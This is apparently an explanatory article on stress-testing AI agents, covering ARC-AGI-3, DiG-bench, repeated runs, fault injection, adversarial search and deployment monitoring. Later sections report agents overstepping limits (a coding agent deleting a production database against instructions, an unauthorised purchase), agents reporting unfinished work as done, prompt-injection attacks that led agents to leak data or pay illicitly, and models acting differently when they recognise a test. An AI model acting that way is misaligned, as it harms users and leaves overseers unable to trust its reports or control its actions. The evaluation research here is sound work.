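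If the agents whose scores drop most when decoys are added to the timetable aren't also the ones whose scores drop most when decoys are added to the machine, the decoy curve mainly reflects the timetable task rather than a general ability to handle decoys. This check should compare the drops in score and not just overall rankings, because a strong model can lead in both environments for unrelated reasons.

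### ARC-AGI-3

This check matters most for broad claims, and few benchmarks come with a broader claim than ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation built it to measure how efficiently an agent learns an unfamiliar task. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to act to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning.

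Each game in ARC-AGI-3 opens with an easy level, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoid games that just scale up one mechanic, so there is no difficulty parameter like the number of gaps. This makes it harder to trace failures to one demand, but no single oddity is likely to dominate the total score. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten had finished.

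The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent in *a*, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)², so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. An unfinished level scores zero, and in a game of five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. An agent that uses fewer actions than the human can score above 100 percent on a level. The paper gives the maximum as 115 percent, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring, which would allow 132 percent. A separate cap keeps the score for the whole game from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed.

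This formula combines how far an agent gets with how many actions it takes. An agent that completes the first three of five levels in as many actions as the human scores 40 percent, while an agent that completes all five in twice as many actions scores 25 percent. The test also stops an agent after five times the median human number of actions, and a level finished just before that point earns only about 4 percent. A reader who wants to know whether agents can work out the games should therefore look at completed levels separately from the score.

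### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

The spring scores are out of date, because the test went from a floor effect to a ceiling effect in about eight months. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models in the paper, at 0.50 percent. By July 24, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent.

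Part of the rise came from the scaffold, usually called a harness. The standard harness carried only the model's reply from one turn to the next. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 99.9 percent when an OpenAI adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed a provider's adapter to reach 100 percent. GPT-6.2's score is therefore not directly comparable with those from the spring.

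François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and were not developed for this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him objecting to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. His distinction is sensible, since few people who deploy agents would want them to lose their reasoning after every move. But the 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra means that its standard score partly measured how well it coped without its earlier reasoning.

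Another problem is that a harness written for particular games may not help on others. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87, but it scored 0 on BP35 with or without the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. But the paper's list of the three games the researchers worked from includes neither TR87 nor BP35. The scores show that a strategy can suit one game and be useless in another, though they are weaker evidence of a difference between known and unknown games.

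The foundation also concluded from the TR87 result that neither reading the grid nor the interface format was limiting models. One game is weak evidence for that, and a harness may do part of the grid reading for the model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores later showed that the way a model connects to the game can greatly affect its performance.

An agent may also fail because it mistakes a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, and spends its actions on the wrong goal. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but a model that has read about thousands of games may find one anyway. The agent's recorded reasoning can reveal this mistake. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. If changing the colours and shapes stops the confusion and the agent then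 succeeds, the failure came from the game's appearance rather than its rules.

### What agreement with ARC-AGI-2 adds

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of still puzzles in which the model infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. Nine of the models that ARC Prize listed between October 7 and November 20 have scores on both tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
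| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The rank correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence of convergent validity than it looks, because most of it comes from the gap between the four leading models and the other five. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.3. The two tests also share designers and both use coloured grids, and the leading models would probably score higher on many tests that don't involve learning new rules.

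Developers may also have trained models on similar tasks. The foundation suspects that this happened with the first two benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grid to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. If developers trained later models on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3, scores could rise without a matching improvement in the models' ability to learn other unfamiliar tasks. Testing the models in a second environment from different designers would help to show whether that ability had improved.

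### Two environments that disagree

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) built such an environment. Its 70 games have hidden rules and goals, but the agent sees short strings of text instead of a coloured grid. In one game, the agent has to discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games have a creative mode where the agent can experiment without using up its steps for the level. At least one person beat every game on a first attempt. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench doesn't penalise slow exploration as long as the agent stays within its limits.

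Both benchmarks are supposed to test whether an agent can discover how an unfamiliar world works. Their results from the spring and summer of 2026 agree in one respect and disagree in two:

| | ARC-AGI-3 | DiG-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 percent | Won 18 of 70 games |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 percent | Won 50 of 70 games |
| Opus 5 in the Prime Agent scaffold | 95.5 percent on the public games | No improvement on the 20 hardest games |

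Opus 5 is well ahead of Gemini on both tests, which could be because the tests measure the same capability or because of a general difference between the models. Gemini won a quarter of the DiG-bench games but scored only 0.40 percent on the other test, and someone who saw only that score might conclude that it could hardly discover hidden rules at all.

Battleday and colleagues looked for a cause by rewriting five of ARC-AGI-3's public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as they could. Gemini cleared every level of all five. Its best runs averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for the best human attempts, although the medians were almost the same. This suggests that much of the original difficulty came from seeing and reasoning about the grid.

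The experiment can't show how much the switch to text mattered, because several other things changed too. Gemini's 0.40 percent came from private games, which the foundation made harder than the public ones. It was also an efficiency score from a different harness, while the text result used the best available runs. Some of the original puzzles were spatial and had no exact equivalent in text. A cleaner comparison would give Gemini both versions of the same five games with the same harness, step limit and scoring.

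The Prime Agent result is harder to explain. It scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, far above Opus 5's official score. The public games are easier, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If Prime Agent made Opus 5 better at discovering rules in general, it should have helped on DiG-bench too. It may help with something specific to ARC-AGI-3, such as handling the grid. Another possibility is that the basic DiG-bench harness already preserved the model's reasoning between turns, so a scaffold had less to fix.

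Chance could also have hidden a gain. Most pairs of model and game had only one run, and with 20 games the standard error of a success rate near 50 percent is about 11 points. A gain of 10 points could easily have been missed, but probably not one of 50. For now, the results support a claim about Prime Agent on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but not one about discovery in general. Running the November models on DiG-bench's 49 private games would be a similar check on the rise to 100 percent.

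### Predict which agents a parameter should hurt

If a difficulty parameter measures a particular demand, raising it should most reduce the performance of agents that are weak at meeting that demand. The tester should write down this prediction before running any tests, because almost any pattern of results is easy to explain afterwards.

If the number of gaps is meant to test whether an agent can fit a long record in its context window, the same model should start to fail earlier with a 272,000-token window than with a million-token one, at least once the record outgrows the smaller window. If performance drops at the same point with both, well before either window is full, lack of space can't be the reason. The 30-step limit in bsuite's memory experiment fits this kind of prediction.

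Altering an agent is often easier than finding one with the right weakness. Battleday and colleagues reasoned that if DiG-bench is hard because agents must discover the rules, an agent that already knows them should find the games easy. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 without the description, and almost stopped using the creative mode.

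This result is some of the best evidence of construct validity in any of these benchmarks. If Gemini had still lost most games, the difficulty would have come from planning, long records or something else in the interface. The result covers only one model, and it doesn't show that every game demands the same kind of discovery. A tester could run a similar check on the timetable by marking the decoys in the list of candidates. If success at 15 gaps hardly improved, something other than finding the decoys would be making those instances hard.

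### Study the tasks that break the prediction

Some tasks will always be harder or easier than the tester expects. Statisticians call the difference between observed and predicted difficulty a residual. In the timetable example, the tester would predict each instance's difficulty from its gaps and decoys, then read the instances with the largest residuals. If the unexpectedly hard ones all had the correct course at the bottom of a list, the answer's position would be affecting the curve, which would count against the test.

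Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict difficulty across very different tasks (a rollout is one attempt by an agent). They assembled 415,470 outcomes from 17 agent benchmarks, and their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 model-scaffold combinations. They used a Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty from the outcomes. They then tried to predict how difficult each task was relative to others in the same benchmark, using information available before any agent had run.

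Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reasoned about each task from its description. Smaller language models then processed the reasoning, and a program calculated the entropy of their predictions, which measures uncertainty about each next token. The full predictor also used the structure of the description and a numerical summary of the reasoning's content. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

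| Information used | Benchmarks seen in training | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The predictor learned something about difficulty, but much of what it learned applied only to the benchmarks it was trained on. In a related comparison of statistical methods, the method that did best on familiar benchmarks (correlation 0.475) did worst on new ones (0.130). A measure of difficulty that a tester tunes on one environment can likewise work poorly on others.

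Krsteski and Meyer also show that AUC, a popular measure of accuracy, can mislead. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On their data, a predictor that assigned the same difficulty to every task still had an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A predictor that used only the average difficulty of each benchmark reached 0.806, although it couldn't rank tasks by difficulty within a benchmark.

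They suggest using residuals to find faulty tasks, and give two examples from SWE-bench Verified. A task that lacked necessary information was harder than predicted, with a residual of +1.41. Another that models had probably seen in training was easier than predicted, with a residual of −0.56. Both residuals have the expected sign, but the predictor had given the two tasks the same difficulty, 0.05, so their observed success rates of 9 and 72 percent would have separated them just as well.

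The examples also come from an audit by OpenAI that found material problems in 59.4 percent of 138 frequently failed tasks, so even picking from these tasks at random would often turn up a faulty one. Showing that residuals help find faulty tasks would require inspecting tasks with large and small residuals, without knowing which were which, and comparing the fault rates. Until someone does this, a large residual is a good reason to read a task but not to delete it.

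### What makes software issues hard

Prediction works better within one kind of work. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed 45,769 tasks that involved fixing a problem in a software project. The same agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, attempted each task an average of 4.8 times. It solved 49.8 percent of the tasks on every attempt, 17.7 percent on some and 32.5 percent on none, a sharper split than METR found for GPT-5.

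Al-Haque and Johnson described each task by 54 features of the correct code change, the project and the written instructions. A statistical model trained on four fifths of the tasks predicted whether the agent would solve each remaining one at least once:

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.599 |
| Project only | 0.839 |
| Correct change only | 0.846 |
| Correct change and project | 0.861 |
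| All | 0.863 |

There was only one agent, so differences between agents can't inflate these figures. The most important features were how many lines the correct change deletes, how many separate places it touches and how far apart those places are. The instructions mattered more for tasks of middling difficulty than for the hardest ones. A feature of the instructions was among the five largest influences on 70.3 percent of predictions for middling tasks, compared with 6.8 percent for the hardest.

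This supports the idea that difficulty lies more in a task's structure than in its wording, as a tester who adds gaps to a timetable hopes. But the figure for project features is probably too high. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, and the tasks came from only 1,553 projects, or about 29 tasks per project. A model can therefore learn that tasks from a certain project usually fail, then identify that project by its size. Splitting the data by project would show how much the 0.839 depends on this.

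The features are also only correlated with difficulty. Large, scattered changes may be hard because agents lose track of them, or because the tests for such changes are stricter. To find out, a tester could write pairs of tasks that require the same edits, with one task keeping them in a single file and the other spreading them over several. Testing a second agent that searches through files differently would show whether the pattern comes from the tasks or is specific to Qwen.

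### Rating tasks by what they demand

All these checks would be easier if testers could rate the demands of any task on common scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes 18 such scales. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual or long a task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and examples for every level.

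GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The ratings showed that some benchmarks test much more than their stated subject. For instance, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Other benchmarks covered such a narrow range that they could hardly detect an improvement.

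To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions where no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand, and its ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, that level was 4.3. The model answered 62 percent of the selected questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push this average below 40 percent, but the measured ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

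Zhou and colleagues' scale for length, which they call volume, applies directly to the timetable. They use the term amalgamation for making a test harder by combining many easy items, such as ten simple additions that all have to be right. Adding gaps without decoys does much the same thing, so a rater should give those timetables a higher score for volume and the same score for reasoning. If adding decoys also left the reasoning score unchanged, the tester would have to reconsider what the decoys measure.

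The ratings can also predict results. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the ratings and tested it on benchmarks left out of its training. The average AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.84 on new questions from the benchmarks used in training. Predictors that used the text of the questions had a much larger drop. Krsteski and Meyer's warning about AUC partly applies here, because a predictor can get a good value by separating harder benchmarks from easier ones, without identifying which questions within a benchmark are hard.

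The scales are a promising but largely untried remedy for idiosyncratic agent tests. Few of the 20 benchmarks involve acting over many steps, only about 300 questions tested the modelling of other minds, and the models are old. Environments are also harder to rate in advance than questions, because their demands depend on what the agent does. For example, an agent that checks each course against the running total faces an easier problem than one that fills the timetable first and then looks for the mistake. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 dimensions from this framework to choose smaller sets of test questions, which is useful but doesn't address the difficulty of rating environments.

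### Do harder tests resemble real work?

A test can pass every check so far and still be a poor measure of how well agents do the work people want from them. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7 percent used invented tasks for at least part of the test. Only 31.2 percent included a comparison of results with a more realistic setting.

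A harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. An office worker may have to match invoices from several sources, but rarely has to rebuild a damaged index to open them. The training gains from scaled environments suggest that such obstacles teach something useful for ordinary tasks, but they don't show that a test with these obstacles predicts which agents will do those tasks well.

ARC Prize argues that its games, like real tasks, require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. That is a reason to expect performance on the games to be related to performance on real tasks, but only a comparison of results can establish this. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and, by Anthropic's figures, 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The two percentages measure different things, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning,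 but they show that a model can get near-perfect results on unfamiliar games and still fail most of a set of paid projects.

A model may also recognise an artificial setting as a test and behave differently from how it would in real work.

Realistic tests also have drawbacks. Real projects differ in many ways at once, people often have to judge the results, and testers can't add exactly five more gaps to a client's request. An artificial environment is better for finding out which demand causes a failure. It can be useful without looking like real work, just as an optician's letter chart can help identify people who shouldn't drive without looking like a road.

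The tester can check the connection with a small sample of real tasks. For the timetable, the sample might be 40 scheduling jobs from a university office, sorted by staff according to how many decisions depend on one another. Before running the agents on these jobs, the tester would use the decoy curves to predict which agents' scores will drop most on the jobs with many dependencies. If these predictions are no more accurate than ones based on the agents' average scores on unrelated benchmarks, the timetable has not been shown to measure anything that matters in that office.

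## Other ways to stress-test an agent

A difficulty curve covers only the kind of difficulty the tester chose to vary, so it misses many failures that matter in practice. An agent that can fill 15 gaps in a timetable may still get the same 5-gap timetable right on one attempt and wrong on the next, or trust a price that a faulty tool returned. Testers look for such failures by repeating runs, disturbing the environment, deliberately searching for weaknesses, assigning real work, and watching agents in use.

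### Repeating the same task

The simplest of these methods is to run the agent on one instance several times from the same starting state. If the runs are independent, their chances of success multiply, so an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of three successes in a row and a 12 percent chance of twenty in a row.

This calculation works for a single task but not for an average over many, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as finding a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. They derived the tasks from more than 10 million requests to personal assistants and filled the workspaces with files, some of them outdated or contradictory. With three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each, there were 53,100 runs.

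GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, passing 62.5 percent of single attempts. If it had the same 62.5 percent chance on every task, it would pass all three attempts on 24 percent of tasks and at least one on 95 percent. It actually passed all three on 48.8 percent and at least one on 75.1 percent, so it failed all three on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on another quarter. A difficulty curve averages these cases together, which hides the difference between consistent and occasional failure. That difference matters to users, who can give a person the tasks the agent predictably fails but have to check everything if its failures are unpredictable.

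*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, to run each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records, so one attempt can't affect the next. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through tools, and a program then compares the records with the required result. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that tells a traveller it has requested a quiet room, although the request field in the booking is still empty. The table combines Microsoft's published results.

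| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, further trained | 60.8% | 446 | 107 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level on single attempts, but Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks every time. Kimi-K3 found a solution to more tasks than any other model in the table and could seldom repeat it. The last two rows show that training raised Qwen's average mainly by making it repeat solutions it could already find. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* adds that GPT-6 Astra averaged seven points less than GPT-5.4 but passed 231 tasks all 20 times. (For Kimi-K3, Li and colleagues report an all-20 rate of 17.6 percent, whereas 68 of 507 is 13.4 percent,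 so the paper may use an estimate instead of a count.)

Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86 percent.

Repeats also magnify the effect of scoring errors. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct work at random, a perfect agent will pass all 20 runs on only 36 percent of tasks. ThinkingBox mostly avoids this problem by checking records with a program. ShellBench uses a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge 90 of its tasks, and also tests that model. In a separate check, the automated judge graded the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the mixed results in ShellBench could therefore come from the judge.

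Strict scoring can hide what an agent did well, too. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed, because most of the others failed to name all the files that supported the choice. However, strict scoring also reveals safety violations that a curve counting only correct results would not show. Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 9.9 percent still broke a safety requirement, for instance by revealing a private calendar entry. The safety figures are rough, because human graders confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they reviewed.

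In ShellBench, average scores varied much more across models (18.8 to 62.5 percent) than across scaffolds (42.9 to 45.2 percent). Scaffolds mattered about as much as models in the ClawEnvKit comparison, but that comparison included a bare loop and measured the scaffold effect with one small model. Scaffolds also had large effects on particular models in ShellBench that the averages don't show. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2 percent in Claude Code and about 63 to 65 percent in each of the other four scaffolds.

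### Measuring consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of customer service. Results varied from run to run, even though they set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it.

One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. The first version of the formula gave zero to every mixed result, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. It used an estimate of variance meant for inferring a wider population from a sample. With five runs, this made the variance 1.25 times its possible maximum, which produced a negative score that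 the program changed to zero. Several readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction.

An agent that fails all five attempts also scores 1, so this measure has to be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 16.7 percent of the time and has a consistency score of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 scored by an agent that succeeds 79.1 percent of the time.

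Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months, agents became more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their overall reliability score averages consistency with two other groups of measures, one of which was already close to its maximum for many models, and this limited how much the score could rise. Their finding that agents often fail to repeat their successes is better supported, since ThinkingBox and ShellBench found the same with other tasks.

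Repeating a task doesn't show how an agent will perform on harder ones. An agent that correctly fills a timetable with 5 gaps 20 times out of 20 may still fail most of the time with 15 gaps, and finding this out requires testing it across a range of difficulty levels.

### Disturbing the environment

A disturbance test keeps the task and its difficulty the same but makes something go wrong while the agent works. The tester runs the same instances with and without the disturbance and compares the success rates.

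*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) stress-tests agents with a grid game. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but normally sees only a five-by-five window of cells. Observations can be wrong, hazards can spread, and the game can move the agent to another cell without warning. With every disturbance switched on, GPT-5.2 won 48 percent of games on the smallest grid and 26 percent on the largest.

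To find out which disturbance hurt performance, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka turned off all the disturbances, then varied them one at a time. Oddly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, and moderate noise seemed to help some models. The researchers suggest that disruption can push an agent to explore. They may be right, but each win rate comes from only five games, so even a difference between two wins and five could easily be chance.

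One of the disturbances, adding hidden cells, conceals part of the map but also adds places where a needed key fragment might turn up. The default map contains only two of the three fragments, so the third has to come from a hidden cell or from one of two rule tiles, and each rule tile yields one at most half the time. By this description, even a perfect player would lose about a quarter of the games without hidden cells. A tester therefore has to check solvability both with and without the disturbance.

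Tool faults are closer to what agents encounter in real use. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a run with working tools, then replays it with a tool response altered. The replay uses the recorded responses until the agent does something different, then switches to live tools. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, which covered 12 kinds of fault, and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeout errors from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent. When a tool returned out-of-date information, that agent passed only 3 or 4 of 10 scenarios whatever the remedy, presumably because there was no error to prompt a retry.

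This difference helps explain why the results in Princeton University's tracker look much better. Twelve of the 15 agents there kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when tools failed, but the faults were mainly problems with connections, logins and tool calls, which tend to produce visible errors. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, with agents keeping between 76 and 96 percent of it.

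Rabanser and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty. If that holds generally, testing an agent at different difficulty levels can't replace testing it under disturbances. The evidence is limited, though, because scores were near the maximum, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

Several details affect whether a fault test is fair:

- The fault has to occur. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts fired in 99 percent of trials, but the removal of a particular tool and changes to its format fired in only 71 and 74 percent, because the agent sometimes never called the tool. Counting the other trials as successes would overstate robustness.
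- The agent needs some way to notice the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the correct value in one run and not in another, even if both runs have the same fault and the same outcome. Acting on a false value is a clearer failure when the agent has seen evidence against it.
- Longer tasks should not get more faults by accident. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies faults at each step. At 10 percent per step, 41 percent of five-step tasks and 79 percent of fifteen-step tasks will have at least one fault. One fault per run avoids mixing the effect of faults with that of length.

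A disturbance test finds only the problems that the tester thought to include. If it is run at only one difficulty level, it also can't show the difficulty at which an undisturbed agent starts to fail.

### Searching for failures

In an adversarial search, a person or program tries inputs, keeps the ones that come closest to making the agent fail, and varies them until the agent fails. The search doesn't have to make the task harder in any ordinary sense.

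The clearest example comes from the game of Go, where Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program in 2022 to attack KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by leading KataGo into a mistake that a normal opponent would rarely provoke, and a human expert later learned to do the same without a computer's help. Testing KataGo against ever stronger ordinary opponents would probably never have revealed this weakness. Later work found that defences could stop the known attacks but not newly trained attackers.

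Agents that read email and web pages face a similar problem with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 made an agent break a policy, for example by disclosing private data or making an illicit payment. The method still applies, although the agents tested are now old.

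The success rate of about 3 percent in that competition doesn't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause them and could copy and refine whatever worked. Finding a failure proves that a weakness exists, but to learn how often it will cause failures, the tester needs a random sample of the inputs that the agent will receive.

Suppose one invoice in 50,000 has a layout that makes an agent pay the wrong supplier. A search might find such a layout in an afternoon, while a random sample of 1,000 invoices would have only a 2 percent chance of including one. The weakness may be tolerable if the layout occurs only by accident, but its natural frequency hardly matters if a fraudster can produce it at will, because every invoice from the fraudster will have it.

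A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because a better attacker might have succeeded. A search also doesn't measure how an agent's ordinary success rate changes as tasks get longer.

### Assigning real work

Another approach is to give agents jobs that people have been paid to do. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects from fields such as game development and data analysis, and an agent's score is the share of its results that would be acceptable as commissioned work. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reports the first results, from October 2025. The best agent, made by Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, and the other five completed between 0.8 and 2.1 percent. The agents earned $1,810 of a possible $143,991, or 1.3 percent, which suggests that they mostly completed the cheaper projects.

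In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on commissioned projects and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. On ShellBench, Astra scored 62.5 percent and Fable 61.9, so two models that score almost the same on everyday tasks can differ widely on commissioned projects. The difference could come from the length of the projects, the software they require, the standard of finish, or the settings Anthropic used, but we can't tell which from the scores.

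A difficulty sweep could help to separate these explanations, but it would miss demands that its designer left out, such as understanding what a client wants. Real projects include many such demands without anyone having to list them, but collecting and judging them costs much more than generating timetables. How well a fixed collection distinguishes between models also changes over time. In October 2025 scores on the index were too close to the bottom of the scale to distinguish models well, but a year later it clearly separated the leading ones.

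### Watching agents in use

Observing agents in deployment can reveal failures that no tester thought of. Rabanser and colleagues describe three cases. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, made an unauthorised $31.43 purchase. When ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question, in effect running a repeat test, it gave them different wrong answers.

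Rabanser and colleagues argue, with the benefit of hindsight, that tests of consistency, robustness and safety could have revealed each of these weaknesses before release. It is easy to design a test for database deletion after an agent has deleted a database, but before the incident that test would have been one of thousands of possibilities. Incidents are most useful for improving the next round of tests. For example, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of tool faults on incidents recorded in 1,774 software repositories, so that common faults get more weight than rare ones.

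When a deployed agent's success rate changes, the cause is hard to isolate because many things change at once. Suppose an agent handles 95 percent of simple invoices and 70 percent of complicated ones correctly. If simple invoices make up 80 percent of its work, its overall success rate is 90 percent. If staff come to trust the agent and send it equal numbers of both, the rate falls to 82.5 percent, although the agent is no worse at either kind. In the same month, the developer may also have updated the model, and a supplier may have changed its invoice template.

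Often nobody knows whether a run succeeded. In ThinkingBox, Microsoft found that 67 percent of failed runs looked complete. In these runs, the agent had changed at least one record, the last tool response contained no explicit error, and the final message indicated that the work was finished. A company that relies on complaints and error logs would miss many such failures, especially when the customer doesn't notice. It can learn more by auditing a random sample of finished work and by replaying recorded failures in a copy of the system, changing one condition at a time. It can also assign cases at random to the old and new versions of an agent, so that both get a similar mix of work.

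### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harder can the task get before the agent fails? | Difficulty scaling | Moderate: a generator and many instances per level | Failures unrelated to the chosen parameter |
| Will the agent succeed every time? | Repeated runs | Low to set up, but runs multiply quickly | Tasks unlike the ones repeated |
| Does the agent cope when something goes wrong? | Single disturbances | Moderate: controlled faults and paired runs | Faults the tester didn't include |
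| Can anyone make the agent fail badly? | Adversarial search | Open-ended, with skilled people or a strong attacking model | How common the failure is |
| Can the agent do work that people pay for? | Real projects | High: collecting projects and judging results | Why the agent failed |
| What goes wrong in actual use? | Observation in deployment | Continuous auditing, plus the harm from failures | Causes, and failures nobody notices |

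*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs, changes to the task and tool faults in one design, which can show whether the changes and faults make each other worse. But with five difficulty levels, six disturbance conditions and ten repeats, 1,000 runs would cover only about three task instances per combination of level and disturbance. A tester limited to 1,000 runs usually learns more by splitting them among separate tests.

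### A plan for 1,000 runs

Suppose a company wants an agent to match supplier invoices with purchase orders and delivery records, then enter a payment or pass the invoice to a person. The company can do 1,000 test runs in a copy of its accounting system. A reasonable split would be 400 runs on a difficulty sweep, 300 on disturbances, 200 on repeats and 100 on adversarial search.

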